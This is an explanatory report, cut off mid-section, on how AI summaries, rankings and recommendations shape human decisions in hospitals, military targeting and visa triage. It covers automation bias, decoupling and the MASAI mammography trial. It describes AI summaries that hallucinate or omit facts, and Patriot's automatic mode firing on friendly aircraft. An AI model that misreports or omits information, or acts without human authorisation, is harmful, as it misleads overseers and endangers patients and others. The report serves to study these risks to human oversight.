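# How AI summaries, rankings and recommendations shape decisions before people make them

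## How a case is prepared by AI before a person decides

AI preparation is the filtering, ranking, summarising, recommending and drafting that an AI system does on a case before a person decides it. Employers encounter it when software sorts job applications, doctors when they open a patient's chart, and military staffs when a screen shows them possible targets. Much of this software is called decision support systems, meaning software that gathers data and offers assessments or options to a person who decides. The decision point is the step at which a named person is formally responsible for choosing or approving. The choice set is the set of options that person actually sees at that step.

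Rules on AI depend heavily on human involvement when a decision is made. European data protection law provides for human intervention in automated decisions, the EU's AI Act requires human oversight, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes such oversight as the safeguard that every regime relies on. But software may have worked on a case several times before it reaches the person who decides.

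### One patient's record, step by step

The steps are easiest to follow in a hospital, because hospitals publish fairly exact accounts of their tools. The patient here is a composite, because the tools come from several American hospitals and may not all be used at any one of them.

The first step is to collect the patient's records. A long-term record can hold hundreds to thousands of notes, according to *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models*, and Lammert (2025) reports that one patient in five arrives with around 200,000 words of them. On a panel covered in *Doctors are embracing AI, with reservations* (Gross, 2026), the family physician Joel Gordon compared the length of such a file to *Moby-Dick* and said that an emergency doctor has only minutes for it. Stanford's hospitals have built ChatEHR, which lets staff ask a large language model about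 a patient's chart. Users first pick data sources and a time range from a menu. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) found that a third of sessions drew on every available type of data, and more than half included records from other institutions. Collecting records this way can therefore add material that a hurried doctor would never have opened. It also leaves out anything beyond the chosen sources and dates, but here the doctor chose those limits and knows what they are.

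Other tools filter on the user's behalf. Epic, whose software holds the patient records of many American hospitals, supplied UC San Diego with a summary tool that took in three kinds of note: hospital discharge summaries, emergency physicians' notes and outpatient physicians' notes. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* puts the tool's limit at 8,192 tokens (words or pieces of words) for the notes and the summary together. A more recent Epic tool, on trial at the University of California, Los Angeles, picks recent notes automatically unless the clinician selects them by hand. It stops at 30 notes or 24,000 characters, according to the trial's registry entry as reproduced by Tundra Space. That is roughly 4,000 English words, or about 2 per cent of the notes for the patient with 200,000 words.

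The doctor can still open the other 98 per cent if they have a reason to look. Filtering becomes preselection, which means removing or demoting options before the decision point, when leaving out text also leaves out an option. If the tool reads only recent notes, and the only mention of possible surgery is in a specialist's letter from four years ago, surgery may never be among the options the doctor considers.

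Ranking compares patients with one another. The US government's health technology office, ASTP (2025), uses the term predictive AI for statistical analysis and machine learning that classify individuals or give them a risk score. Such scores are used for triage, which means sorting cases by urgency or importance to decide who is looked at first, by whom, or at all. One Stanford automation screens inpatients for transfer to a unit for less acute cases and saves staff from manually reviewing about 120 charts a day, or about four hours of work. Another flags patients who may be suitable for hospice care, and 81 per cent of clinicians' feedback on its flags was positive. Ranking gives some patients a flag or a place in a queue, but it also removes the occasion for staff to look at everybody else. A clinician can disagree with a flag, but nothing prompts them to think about a patient who has none,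 and the 81 per cent figure does not cover patients whom the system missed. Stanford also tests its automations on sets of cases that clinicians have labelled, which could reveal such misses.

The clinician then gets a summary, which at NYU Langone Health appeared as soon as they opened the chart before a visit, according to *Artificial intelligence-generated encounter summaries*. A summary has to leave out most of the text, and *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* warns that a fluent one may omit an allergy, a failed treatment or a relevant negative finding. Summaries can also contain errors. Shah and colleagues checked 719 ChatEHR summaries from late 2025 against the patient records and estimated 0.73 hallucinations (statements with no support in the record) and 1.60 inaccuracies (statements that contradict it) per summary. Half of the summaries had at most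 one such error. In an earlier sample, the errors mostly concerned the order of events, numerical values such as lab results, who had done what, and the overall direction of care. Their method checks only the statements a summary makes, so it would not count a missing allergy as an error.

An accurate summary may still sway the reader through framing, which means presenting the same facts with a different emphasis, order or tone so that they suggest a different conclusion. "Stable for two years after a severe reaction" and "severe reaction two years ago, stable since" report the same history. A doctor about to prescribe the drug that caused the reaction might well read them differently, but sees only the version the model wrote.

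Systems that recommend or draft go a step further by proposing something to do or to sign. Epic's AI Charting, released in February 2026, turns the conversation in the consulting room into a draft note and queues up orders for the clinician. The clinician gets a ready answer but no longer starts from a blank page, where they might have begun differently. Anchoring and automation bias both matter at this step. Anchoring is the pull of the first answer a person sees on the answer they then give, and it can occur whether that first answer comes from a machine, a colleague or a price tag. Automation bias is specific to machines and means giving a machine's advice too much weight against other available evidence.

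The person makes the decision when they approve what the AI has prepared. Memorial Hermann (2026), a Houston hospital group, describes a typical process in which the AI drafts a message explaining a test result and the clinician reviews, edits and personalises it. The clinician can still open the whole record in a few clicks, but it is harder to say how often anyone does. About three-quarters of ChatEHR sessions consisted of a single question and its answer, so clinicians mostly used it to look things up, but we can't tell from this whether they then checked the answer in the chart. In its training video, Stanford tells clinicians to verify outputs before relying on them for a decision.

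Last, the hospital records the result. Abridge, a company whose software drafts visit notes, says 85 per cent of the drafted content stays in the final version, a figure repeated by WashU, the university in St Louis. That figure could reflect good drafts or careless reviewing. Either way, the signed note becomes part of the chart, and the next summary draws on it. If the draft left out a remark and the doctor did not put it back, it will be missing from the material the next doctor's system collects.

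### Deciding, advising and selecting

A doctor who approves a system's recommendation may have thought about it and agreed, or the approval may be a case of decoupling. In decoupling, a person formally decides, but the action follows the system's recommendation regardless of what that person would have decided alone. Suppose that a doctor working alone would reach the system's answer for 95 patients out of 100. If the doctor approves those 95 recommendations and rejects the other five, the decisions are still the doctor's own. If the doctor approves all 100, five patients get a different outcome from the one the doctor would have chosen alone, and the list of approvals doesn't show which five. A high approval rate is therefore weak evidence of decoupling. To establish it, someone has to find out what the person would have decided without the recommendation, or change the recommendation while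 keeping the file the same and see whether the action changes too. Decoupling can result from automation bias, a shortage of time, or a choice set with only one option.

Discussions of the subject often treat three kinds of system as one. The first kind decides, meaning it acts without a person choosing in each case. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) points out that Patriot and Aegis, American air defence systems of the 1980s, could engage incoming missiles and aircraft automatically once their operators had switched that mode on.

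Other systems advise by giving a person an assessment or an option, which the person may turn down. The military tools defined in IAPS's *AI Decision Support Systems* work this way, processing large volumes of data to generate recommendations for people along the chain of command. Annett and Giordano write that human judgement remains "active, visible, and attributable" with such tools. That is a fair description of the design, but whether it also describes the practice is an empirical question. Cases where it does not are called decoupling.

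A system can select what a person sees without giving any advice. According to the registry entry for the Los Angeles trial, Epic's tool solely provides a summary and does not offer clinical decision support. The tool gives no advice, as the entry says, but it chooses which 30 notes the summary covers. A doctor can reject advice after reading it, but to reject a selection, the doctor would have to know what it left out. *The Triage Trap* (Talbert, 2026) draws the same distinction in military targeting, between misjudging options that are in view (automation bias) and never seeing some options at all (the "triage trap").

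One product may do several of these things, as CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* shows in its account of the US military's main AI platform for intelligence and targeting. At the command responsible for the Middle East, Maven drew on 179 data sources in 2024. For selection, computer-vision models find possible targets in satellite or drone video and mark them with a yellow box. For advice, once the operator picks a target, the software proposes and ranks the aircraft or weapons that could strike it, so that the operator can compare time to strike, distance and fuel. A person then gives the order and, as Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe, the software sends the target data and fire orders to artillery units.

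Canada's system for sorting visitor visa applications prepares cases for officers and also decides part of some cases itself. *Is This Not Enough?* (2026) compares the immigration department's own impact assessment of the system with an outside peer review. The software routes each application to the staff who will process it. Officers formally keep their discretion, but some applicants automatically receive a positive finding on eligibility.

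### How common the practice is

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco report that every US combatant command (the joint headquarters that run American operations in a region or a field such as cyber or transport) had licences for Maven by early 2026. Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (2026) found in September that all of them were using it and that the Pentagon was extending it to logistics, force readiness and budgeting. The head of the agency that then ran part of the programme counted 20,000 active users in 2025. CSIS estimates roughly 80,000 for 2026, but it bases this on a claim from Palantir, which builds the platform, that the number of users doubles every six months. In one much-repeated comparison, which helps explain the military's interest, 20 people with Maven did targeting work that had once taken 2,000.

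The largest usage figure for hospitals comes from the vendor Epic, which reported in February 2026 that clinicians were using its chart summaries more than 16 million times a month, nearly three times as often as in November 2025. Epic did not define what counts as a use in its announcement. The total may include many summaries that nobody read, since at NYU Langone the summary appeared whenever a clinician opened a chart before a visit. By August, more than 300 health systems were using the summaries, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic expands AI ambitions with agent platform, Cosmos-powered predictions and workflow automation* (2026).

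Stanford's logs show more modest use at a single institution. ChatEHR became available to about 7,000 clinicians in September 2025. About 1,075 people completed the training and became routine users, and on a typical day about 100 of them used it, making around three queries each.

Surveys of hospitals fall between the two. ASTP found that 71 per cent of American hospitals had predictive AI built into the patient record in 2024, up from 66 per cent in 2023. Generative AI, which writes summaries and drafts, was less common at that time. TechTarget's *Survey* reports a study that classed 31.5 per cent of hospitals as early adopters. More recently, a market research firm polled 120 health systems in 2026 and found that 75 per cent used at least one AI application, up from 59 per cent in 2025, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Health system AI adoption surges in 2026 with execs reporting increased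 ROI* (2026).

Research on how the tools affect decisions has not kept pace with their adoption. The Los Angeles trial is more careful than most buyers are, randomly assigning 284 clinicians to work with or without the summary tool before the whole health system gets it. Its main outcome is clinicians' self-reported workload, according to UCLA's *Epic Generative Artificial Intelligence Chart Summarization Tool*.

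### Three views of the arrangement

One view is that AI preparation improves human judgement. A doctor can't read 200,000 words before a ten-minute appointment, and a system that finds the relevant page gives the doctor better material and more time to think about it.

A second view is that people trust AI advice too much. Once they have the AI's answer, they give too little weight to contrary evidence, even though it is on the screen or a click away.

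On the third view, the system removes options before anyone can judge them. Even a careful, sceptical reviewer doesn't protect against this, because reviewers can choose only from the options the system leaves in.

The views differ first on what the tool should be compared with. A tool that takes in 2 per cent of the chart may be a large gain over a tired doctor with three minutes and no summary, but a serious loss compared with a colleague who has read the whole chart. The views also differ on where the mistakes happen. If people misjudge what they can see, it might help to train them or to ask for their own opinion before they see the machine's. If the mistakes come from what people were never shown, the remedy has to be in the rules for what a system must show them. Another factual question is whether people spend the time the software saves on checking its work or on the next case.

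## The view that AI preparation improves human judgement

The argument for AI preparation predates the software. Herbert Simon, an American social scientist who won the Nobel prize in economics in 1978, made it in a 1971 essay on organisations that have more information than they can use. Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload* (2015) reprints long extracts. Simon wrote that abundant information makes attention scarce, just as abundant rabbits make lettuce scarce, because information consumes the attention of the people who receive it. Most of the cost of a report therefore falls on its readers. Simon used to suggest that friends work out what their newspaper cost them, including the time they spent reading it.

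Two design rules follow from Simon's argument. A computer or a new department relieves the rest of an organisation only if it takes in more information than it gives out, or in Simon's words, "if it listens and thinks more than it speaks". A manager's information system should reduce the time the manager spends receiving information, rather than try to deliver everything the manager needs. Simon thus accepted that some information must be left out to keep people's attention usable, and people who defend AI preparation today have to accept this too.

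Some AI tools would fail Simon's first rule. A doctor who reads a summary and then checks every line against the chart has more to read than without the summary. The summary saves attention only if the doctor trusts most of it, so the benefit depends on the trust that critics worry about.

### Clerks, staff officers and junior doctors

Defenders also point out that decision-makers have always relied on other people to select what they see. A consultant hears a junior doctor's three-minute account of the night, and a general sees the options that the staff had time to develop. In *Attention and Organizations*, Jonaityte and Warglien list control systems, communication, corporate governance and incentives among the mechanisms that steer attention inside an organisation, and none of these needs a computer. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco class relying on a staff, counting on one's fingers and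 setting a meeting reminder as "cognitive offloading", meaning anything people do to reduce the demands on their own thinking.

Human preparation also has faults, for example in the planning of American air strikes. According to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, planners have mostly built the list of targets in Excel spreadsheets and PowerPoint slides. Classification rules and poor communications often force different headquarters to edit separate copies. If new information moves a building from the target list to the no-strike list, a planner with an old copy may still propose it as a target, and the commander who approves the plan cannot easily notice the mistake.

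Slow preparation also limits the options. The target list closes 36 hours before the aircraft fly. To add a target after that, planners have to reassign aircraft and crews and rework everything that depended on them, and except in simple cases they run out of time. One of the two authors saw this frustrate General Tommy Franks, who commanded the 2003 invasion of Iraq and had to wait three or four days to hit newly urgent targets. Software that reworked the plan in minutes would give a commander options that don't exist in practice today, so AI preparation can add to the available choices as well as reduce them.

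On this view, judgement aided by AI should be compared with that of a tired person who has to review everything. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, a study of the German programme, describes a shortage of radiologists in screening programmes, where they interpret hundreds of images a week, most of which show no sign of cancer.

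### Twenty people instead of 2,000

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco wrote their paper for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, in July 2026. It makes the military version of the case. They define an AI decision support system by six functions:

- ingesting data of all kinds into one knowledge base;
- generating information for each user's role;
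- enabling users to build their own displays and reports;
- automating steps that carry out a decision;
- sharing the knowledge base with other authorised users;
- interfacing with existing systems, so that nobody has to retype anything.

In the second function, software begins to advise. For an artillery officer, it would list likely threats and recommend which to engage first and which units are best placed to do so. The third function could work against Simon's first rule, since staff who can produce a slide deck with a click may well produce more of them.

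Their main evidence that such systems work is a comparison in *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study of how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed Maven. Probasco reports that the corps, with roughly 20 people in its targeting cell, matched the performance of the 2003 Iraq war's cell, which is widely considered the most efficient in American military history and "benefitted from more than two thousand staff members". The corps practised with Maven in a series of exercises that began with simulations and ended with live fire at practice targets. Probasco's team attended one development exercise and interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024.

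The comparison is weaker than the slogan suggests. The Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance, an American advocacy group, also says the result came from exercises, whereas the 2,000 people were fighting a war. Probasco does not say which measure of performance the two cells shared, and chose not to publish details of a system still in use. The two headcounts also may not cover the same jobs, since one is the size of a cell and the other includes a cell's support staff. A large saving in labour is still plausible, because the software replaced a manual process in which staff collected data, matched weapons to targets and sought permission step by step. But the comparison covers only how many people the work took, not how often either cell chose the wrong target.

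Army leaders hope to go further and have units make 1,000 good decisions an hour about which targets to choose or dismiss. If a cell of 20 people split those decisions equally and did nothing else, each person would have 72 seconds per decision. In March 2026, during the American campaign against Iran, Admiral Brad Cooper wrote that "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", and that AI could reduce processes that take hours or days to seconds. Both statements can be true, but working at that speed makes it harder to ensure that humans make the final decisions.

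The 2026 paper extends the argument to two systems that do not yet exist. The first would keep artillery units supplied with ammunition. Units now report their stocks on forms that are reputedly incomplete and inaccurate, and staff turn these into orders by hand. The proposed software would track stocks and planned fire and keep a draft order up to date for a commander to review and send. The second system would shorten the 72-hour cycle for planning air strikes. Assigning aircraft to missions now takes 12 to 18 hours, but with the software it might take a few hours, including human review. The authors would leave the choice of weapons and the detailed planning of each mission to experienced people, because they doubt that software could do either reliably. They base their forecasts for both systems on an analogy with parcel companies such as UPS and FedEx, and say the main obstacle is getting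 the data out of individual units' spreadsheets.

They also list six risks:

- people think less critically once they hand work to the system;
- they put unjustified confidence in its output (automation bias);
- leaders press for fewer people and less time in each decision;
- staff cross-check less, because they assume the software has already done it;
- the data is biased, incomplete or poisoned;
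- the AI itself fails, sometimes while reporting high confidence.

The third risk matters most to the argument, because the benefit to judgement depends on how planners use the time saved. The authors say that planners could use it either to respond faster or to review plans and explore alternatives. Only the second use gives anyone more time to judge. Simon's father had a rule, "Never sign in the presence of a salesman", which Simon valued because it gave people time to find the flaw in an argument. A commander who uses faster preparation to decide faster gives up that time. The authors argue that commanders should weigh these risks against those of the present process, with its outdated lists and late targets. That is reasonable, but nobody has yet measured either set of risks.

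### The Swedish mammography trial

Medicine has better evidence. In the MASAI trial, researchers in southern Sweden randomly assigned 105,934 women to breast screening with or without AI between April 2021 and December 2022. Without AI, two radiologists read every scan, and the second knew what the first had concluded. With AI, software called Transpara first gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. Scans scoring 1 to 9 went to one radiologist, and those scoring 10 went to two.

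The software also marked suspicious areas on scans scoring 8 or more. The radiologists could see the risk score from the start, but they were told to read the scan before switching on the marks. For the riskiest 1 per cent, they were to call the woman back for further tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. Radiologists rolled a die before each session to decide which group's scans they would read.

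Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*, report that screening detected 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the other group, or 6.4 and 5.0 per 1,000 women. False alarms were almost equal, at 772 and 765. Radiologists made 61,248 readings with AI, 44 per cent fewer than the 109,692 they made without it.

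The trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double*, found 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. They tested whether AI-supported screening was at most 20 per cent worse than screening by two radiologists, and the result met that standard. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* attributes the 12 per cent difference to AI. But the difference could be due to chance, because the data are consistent with anything from 35 per cent fewer interval cancers to 18 per cent more.

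Sensitivity, the share of all these cancers that screening caught, rose from 73.8 to 80.5 per cent. Most of that rise comes from the 76 extra cancers found at screening, as the rates imply only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Many of the extra cancers would probably have stayed undetected for at least two years. Finding them early may save lives or lead to treatment that some women did not need. Hernström and colleagues have grounds for optimism, because most of the extra cancers were small, invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes, and the number of low-grade in situ cancers, the kind most likely to be harmless, did not rise. We should learn more from the next screening round.

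### Sorting and marking

The workload fell because the software sorted the scans. About 53,000 scans in the AI group each had one reading, and only the 3,800 with a score of 10, plus a few hundred that the software failed to score, needed a second. With the readings at consensus meetings, where two radiologists discuss difficult cases, the total is very close to the published figure. Marks on an image could not have produced that reduction, because a radiologist still has to read a marked image.

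The extra cancers are harder to attribute. Removing the second reader should, if anything, have reduced the number found. The trial's first report, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues' *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening*, cites a pooled analysis in which two readers found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than one reader did. So the gain probably came from the information radiologists got from the software through the score, the marks and the instruction about the riskiest scans. The trial can't separate the effects of these, because no group had sorting or marks alone.

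*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, reports a Korean study in which radiologists read each scan alone and found 5.70 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support, against 5.01 without it. AI support can therefore raise detection without sorting scans into single and double reading. Subtracting this 14 per cent gain from the Swedish 29 per cent would not give the effect of sorting, because the Korean comparison was with one unaided reader and the Swedish one was with two. The review advises against using a pooled figure for these trials.

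The score may have worked by changing how radiologists read the scans. Lång and colleagues designed the trial, which is the best evidence for AI preparation, "to take advantage of the bias introduced by AI". They expected radiologists who knew before reading a scan that it was low-risk to raise fewer false alarms, and those who knew that it was high-risk to miss fewer cancers.

However, the radiologists recalled only 38.9 per cent of the women whose scans the software had placed in the riskiest group, although they had been told to recall all but the obvious false alarms. This is good evidence against decoupling at high scores, but it is harder to tell at low scores. Between April 2021 and late July 2022, the period that the trial's first report covers, radiologists read 30,464 scans with scores of 1 to 7 and found six cancers, about one in 5,000. At 50 scans an hour, the speed Lång and colleagues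 assume, a radiologist would read for around 100 hours to find each cancer. A low score might make radiologists less careful, or it might only confirm what they would have concluded anyway. Lång told Allegretto, in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*, that the team is now running the same software on the control group's scans to compare how radiologists perform with and without it.

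Larger screening programmes, like the trial, found more cancers with AI. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 screens with AI in Denmark, and that in a German study of 463,094 women it was 6.7 with AI and 5.7 without. Neither programme assigned women at random, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the gain.

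### What a human assistant can do that software can't

One weak point in the comparison with clerks and junior doctors is that a human assistant can be questioned. A consultant can ask a junior doctor why a patient is at the bottom of the list, and may learn something from any hesitation before the answer. A Swedish radiologist who sees a score of 3 cannot ask how the software assessed a faint shadow. Chat tools such as Stanford's ChatEHR do take questions, but if a doctor asks why one left something out, the model generates a new answer that may not describe the actual cause of the omission.

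Defenders can reply that people also invent reasons after deciding, and that software can be tested in ways people can't. Lång's team can run one version of Transpara over tens of thousands of old scans and count its mistakes, which nobody could do with a junior doctor. This reply is strong where the right answer eventually becomes known, as when a biopsy confirms a cancer. It is much weaker for a shortlist of job applicants, because the employer rarely learns how the rejected ones would have done.

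The second weak point is that different assistants make different mistakes, while one version of a model tends to repeat the same mistake on the same kind of case. Two radiologists are worth paying for because one sometimes catches what the other missed. A model's repeated mistakes matter more when many institutions use it. In a possible example from the trial, radiologists in the AI group found more cancers overall but fewer invasive lobular cancers (31 against 40), a type that can be hard to see on a mammogram. The gap may be chance, and Hernström and colleagues cite an earlier study that does not support the idea that the software scores such cancers too low. But if it did, it would do so in every clinic that used that version.

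Defenders reply that a shared error is easier to correct. Probasco reports that soldiers using Maven noticed an algorithm worked less well when the weather changed, and that the developers soon improved it. People share errors too, as the planners with the old target list did. But someone has to notice the error first, and Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco concede that there are generally no tools yet that detect such failures automatically or warn operators when an output is more likely to be wrong.

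### The judgement that remains

Breast screening suits AI unusually well. The radiologist only has to decide whether to call the woman back, and at least one radiologist still looked at every scan. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI and clinical reasoning, finds the strongest evidence of benefit in breast screening and colonoscopy, where software flags findings in images or during a procedure. It treats these separately from open-ended reasoning, in which a doctor has to combine scattered information into a diagnosis and a plan. Chart summaries prepare doctors for open-ended reasoning, so the Swedish results are weak evidence of whether those summaries help.

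The results also do not show that the radiologists judged better. The trial compared one or sometimes two radiologists using software with a pair of radiologists working without it, and it scored the combined result. The radiologists' own judgement might have improved, or it might have worsened slightly while the software more than made up for it. The gain in detection grew from 20 per cent in the first report to 29 per cent in the full group. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists were learning to work with the software and perhaps trusting it more. Greater trust seems to have accompanied better results here, but Lång and colleagues warn that proof of safety could itself lead to over-reliance in time.

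The trial did not measure the time saved either. Lång and colleagues estimate that one radiologist would have needed 4.6 months less to read the first 40,000 women's scans. Gommers told AJMC's *Change is Coming* that the saving could free radiologists "to focus on other clinical tasks" and might shorten waiting times. Ignacio Miranda Gómez, a breast radiologist in Barcelona, similarly described the trial in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* (2026) as a way of "redefining the organisation of work" without replacing the radiologist. This may be the best use of the time for patients, but it differs from the benefit in Simon's argument because the hours go to other patients rather than to a closer look at the same scan.

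The radiologists were also unusually well prepared. Of the 16, 14 had more than five years' experience of breast imaging, and the trial allowed only those with more than two years' experience to read alone with the software. They had learned to read scans without a software score. Future radiologists may see scores from their first day of training, and the trial could not test how well they would judge a scan that the software had scored wrongly.

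## The view that people trust AI advice too much

The Swedish radiologists did well with software that was usually right. Specialists in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, worry more about cases where the software is wrong and people follow it even though they have what they need to notice the mistake.

### Errors of commission and omission

An error of commission means following wrong advice. For example, a doctor might prescribe a drug the system recommends even though the patient's chart records an allergy to it. An error of omission means missing something because the system did not flag it, as when a radiologist misses a visible tumour that the software left unmarked.

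*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by Parasuraman and Manzey, links both automation bias and complacency to attention. Complacency means monitoring an automated process less closely than it needs. It appears when people have several tasks at once and the manual tasks compete with the automated one for their attention. It affects experts as well as beginners, and simple practice does not eliminate it. Automation bias also affects experts, and it occurs in teams as well as individuals. Parasuraman and Manzey conclude that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias.

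If attention is the problem, a more reliable system can make its rare errors harder to catch. Suppose a nurse checks 100 dose recommendations a day. If ten are wrong, the nurse finds mistakes every day and has good reason to keep looking. With only one error in 1,000, a mistake appears about once every ten working days. Checking starts to feel like a waste of time, and the nurse becomes more likely to miss the mistake when it comes.

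The better system is still safer overall. With the worse system, a nurse who catches eight of the ten daily mistakes lets two through every day, whereas with the better one even a nurse who checks nothing lets through one every ten days. But a hospital that relies on nurses to catch the better system's mistakes may find that they catch a much smaller share than it expects.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

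During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, crews of the Patriot air defence system shot down two friendly aircraft. The next year Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the US Army's air defence centre at Fort Bliss, described operators' work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic" and asked researchers how to keep them vigilant.

John Hawley, the Army psychologist who led the resulting study, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes the system's two modes. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises the shot, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Engineers had adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for destroying nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where the traffic is heavier and harder to identify, and the Army at first told units not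 to use the automatic mode. Crews did use it against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991, because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for a person to direct each step. The apparent success led the Army to trust the mode more than it should have.

In the 2003 Iraq war, the US Patriot air defence system classified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar, and later classified a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. Patriot units shot down both aircraft, killing three aircrew. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that American Patriot units fired on 11 targets in the war, and that the other nine were real missiles. Tests had already shown that the system sometimes misclassified aircraft, but the crews' training and procedures didn't account for this. Crews practised fixed drills in a culture of "trusting the system without question".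 Hawley calls the result automation bias and holds designers, trainers and commanders more responsible for it than the crews.

The crews' task was also hard because missiles were far rarer than aircraft. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* cites a Pentagon advisory board's count of nine ballistic missile attacks that Patriot might have had to counter in the first 30 days, against 41,000 flights by aircraft. If every flight had passed a Patriot radar, software that mistook only one in 4,500 for a missile would have produced about as many false alarms as there were real attacks.

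Excessive trust explains the second shootdown less well. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders had batteries keep their launchers on standby, apparently to allow a second check before anything fired. When radar interference produced a false missile track, an officer ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning only that they should prepare. But the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The officer either did not know about the automatic mode or forgot it under pressure, which is different from weighing the machine's answer against other evidence and preferring it.

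Other accounts also look beyond the crews. *Machine Failing* (2024) lists the Patriot shootdowns alongside accidents such as the 2017 collision of the destroyer USS John McCain, and traces them to the way the military develops and buys software. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* compares the Army's Patriot with the Navy's Aegis to show how much an organisation's training and policies affect its use of similar technology. The shootdowns are therefore stronger evidence about preparation than about trust. Hawley, quoted in Breaking Defense (2017), calls Patriot with a poorly trained crew "a de facto fully automated system", which is decoupling in this report's terms.

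### Wrong suggestions and missed cancers

Experiments can isolate the effect of wrong advice better than accident reports can. In the best-known medical experiment, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiologists believed an AI system was suggesting the ratings, but the researchers had set the suggestions themselves. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the remaining 40, 12 were wrong.

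| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of the ratings wrong when the AI's suggestion was wrong. The inexperienced ones rated the system's accuracy at a median of nine out of ten and their own skill at two out of ten, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias, and Mammography Assessment*. Deferring to the system was sensible for anyone who believed those scores.

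The drop of up to 60 points overstates the damage because it compares wrong suggestions with right ones, which helped the radiologists. The experiment did not measure how they would have done with no suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* adds that systems in clinical use are wrong much less often than 12 times in 40. That makes the experiment a poor guide to the total harm in practice. If the argument about attention is right, though, radiologists in practice would catch a smaller share of the errors than those in the experiment did.

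A July 2026 study of omission errors does include the missing comparison. Ten readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For the cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71 per cent without AI to 39 per cent with it, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. Eye-tracking showed that they looked less often and for less time when the AI had wrongly left a case unflagged, as the attention account would predict. The study was small, and the researchers had deliberately included many AI errors in the test set. Still, these cancers were not hidden from the readers, who found most of them when they worked without AI.

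Some of this deference may have little to do with machines. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which doctors received the same incorrect advice, labeled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert, and their accuracy fell by a similar amount. A hospital that relied on a confident senior doctor instead of software might therefore have the same problem, though the mistakes would probably be different.

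### Advice that comes with reasons

Language models can support a wrong diagnosis with fluent medical prose. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial that researchers in Pakistan ran with 44 doctors in the summer of 2025. All the doctors had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to work through six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the doctors got the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers inserted serious errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

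The doctors with the flawed recommendations scored 73.3 per cent for their diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9 per cent for the others, a difference of 14 points after adjustment. Their leading diagnosis was right in 76.1 per cent of cases, against 90.5 per cent for the others. These scores seem to cover all six cases, so the harm in the three altered ones was probably greater than the average. Using the AI was optional, and about 70 per cent of each group used it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

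The course did not fully protect these doctors. It may have helped, but the trial could not show this because it had no untrained group. It also had no group working without AI. In *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2026) describe a simulation with 223 health professionals that included a baseline without AI. Correct AI advice made accurate decisions much more likely, and wrong advice lowered accuracy below the baseline.

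Some people hope that doctors will spot bad advice if they can see the reasoning behind it. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 101 American radiologists, who each diagnosed 20 cases from a short description and one or more images. A control group worked without AI. The others saw output from GPT-4, an older model, in one of three formats: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with a short justification for each, or step-by-step reasoning that led to one diagnosis.

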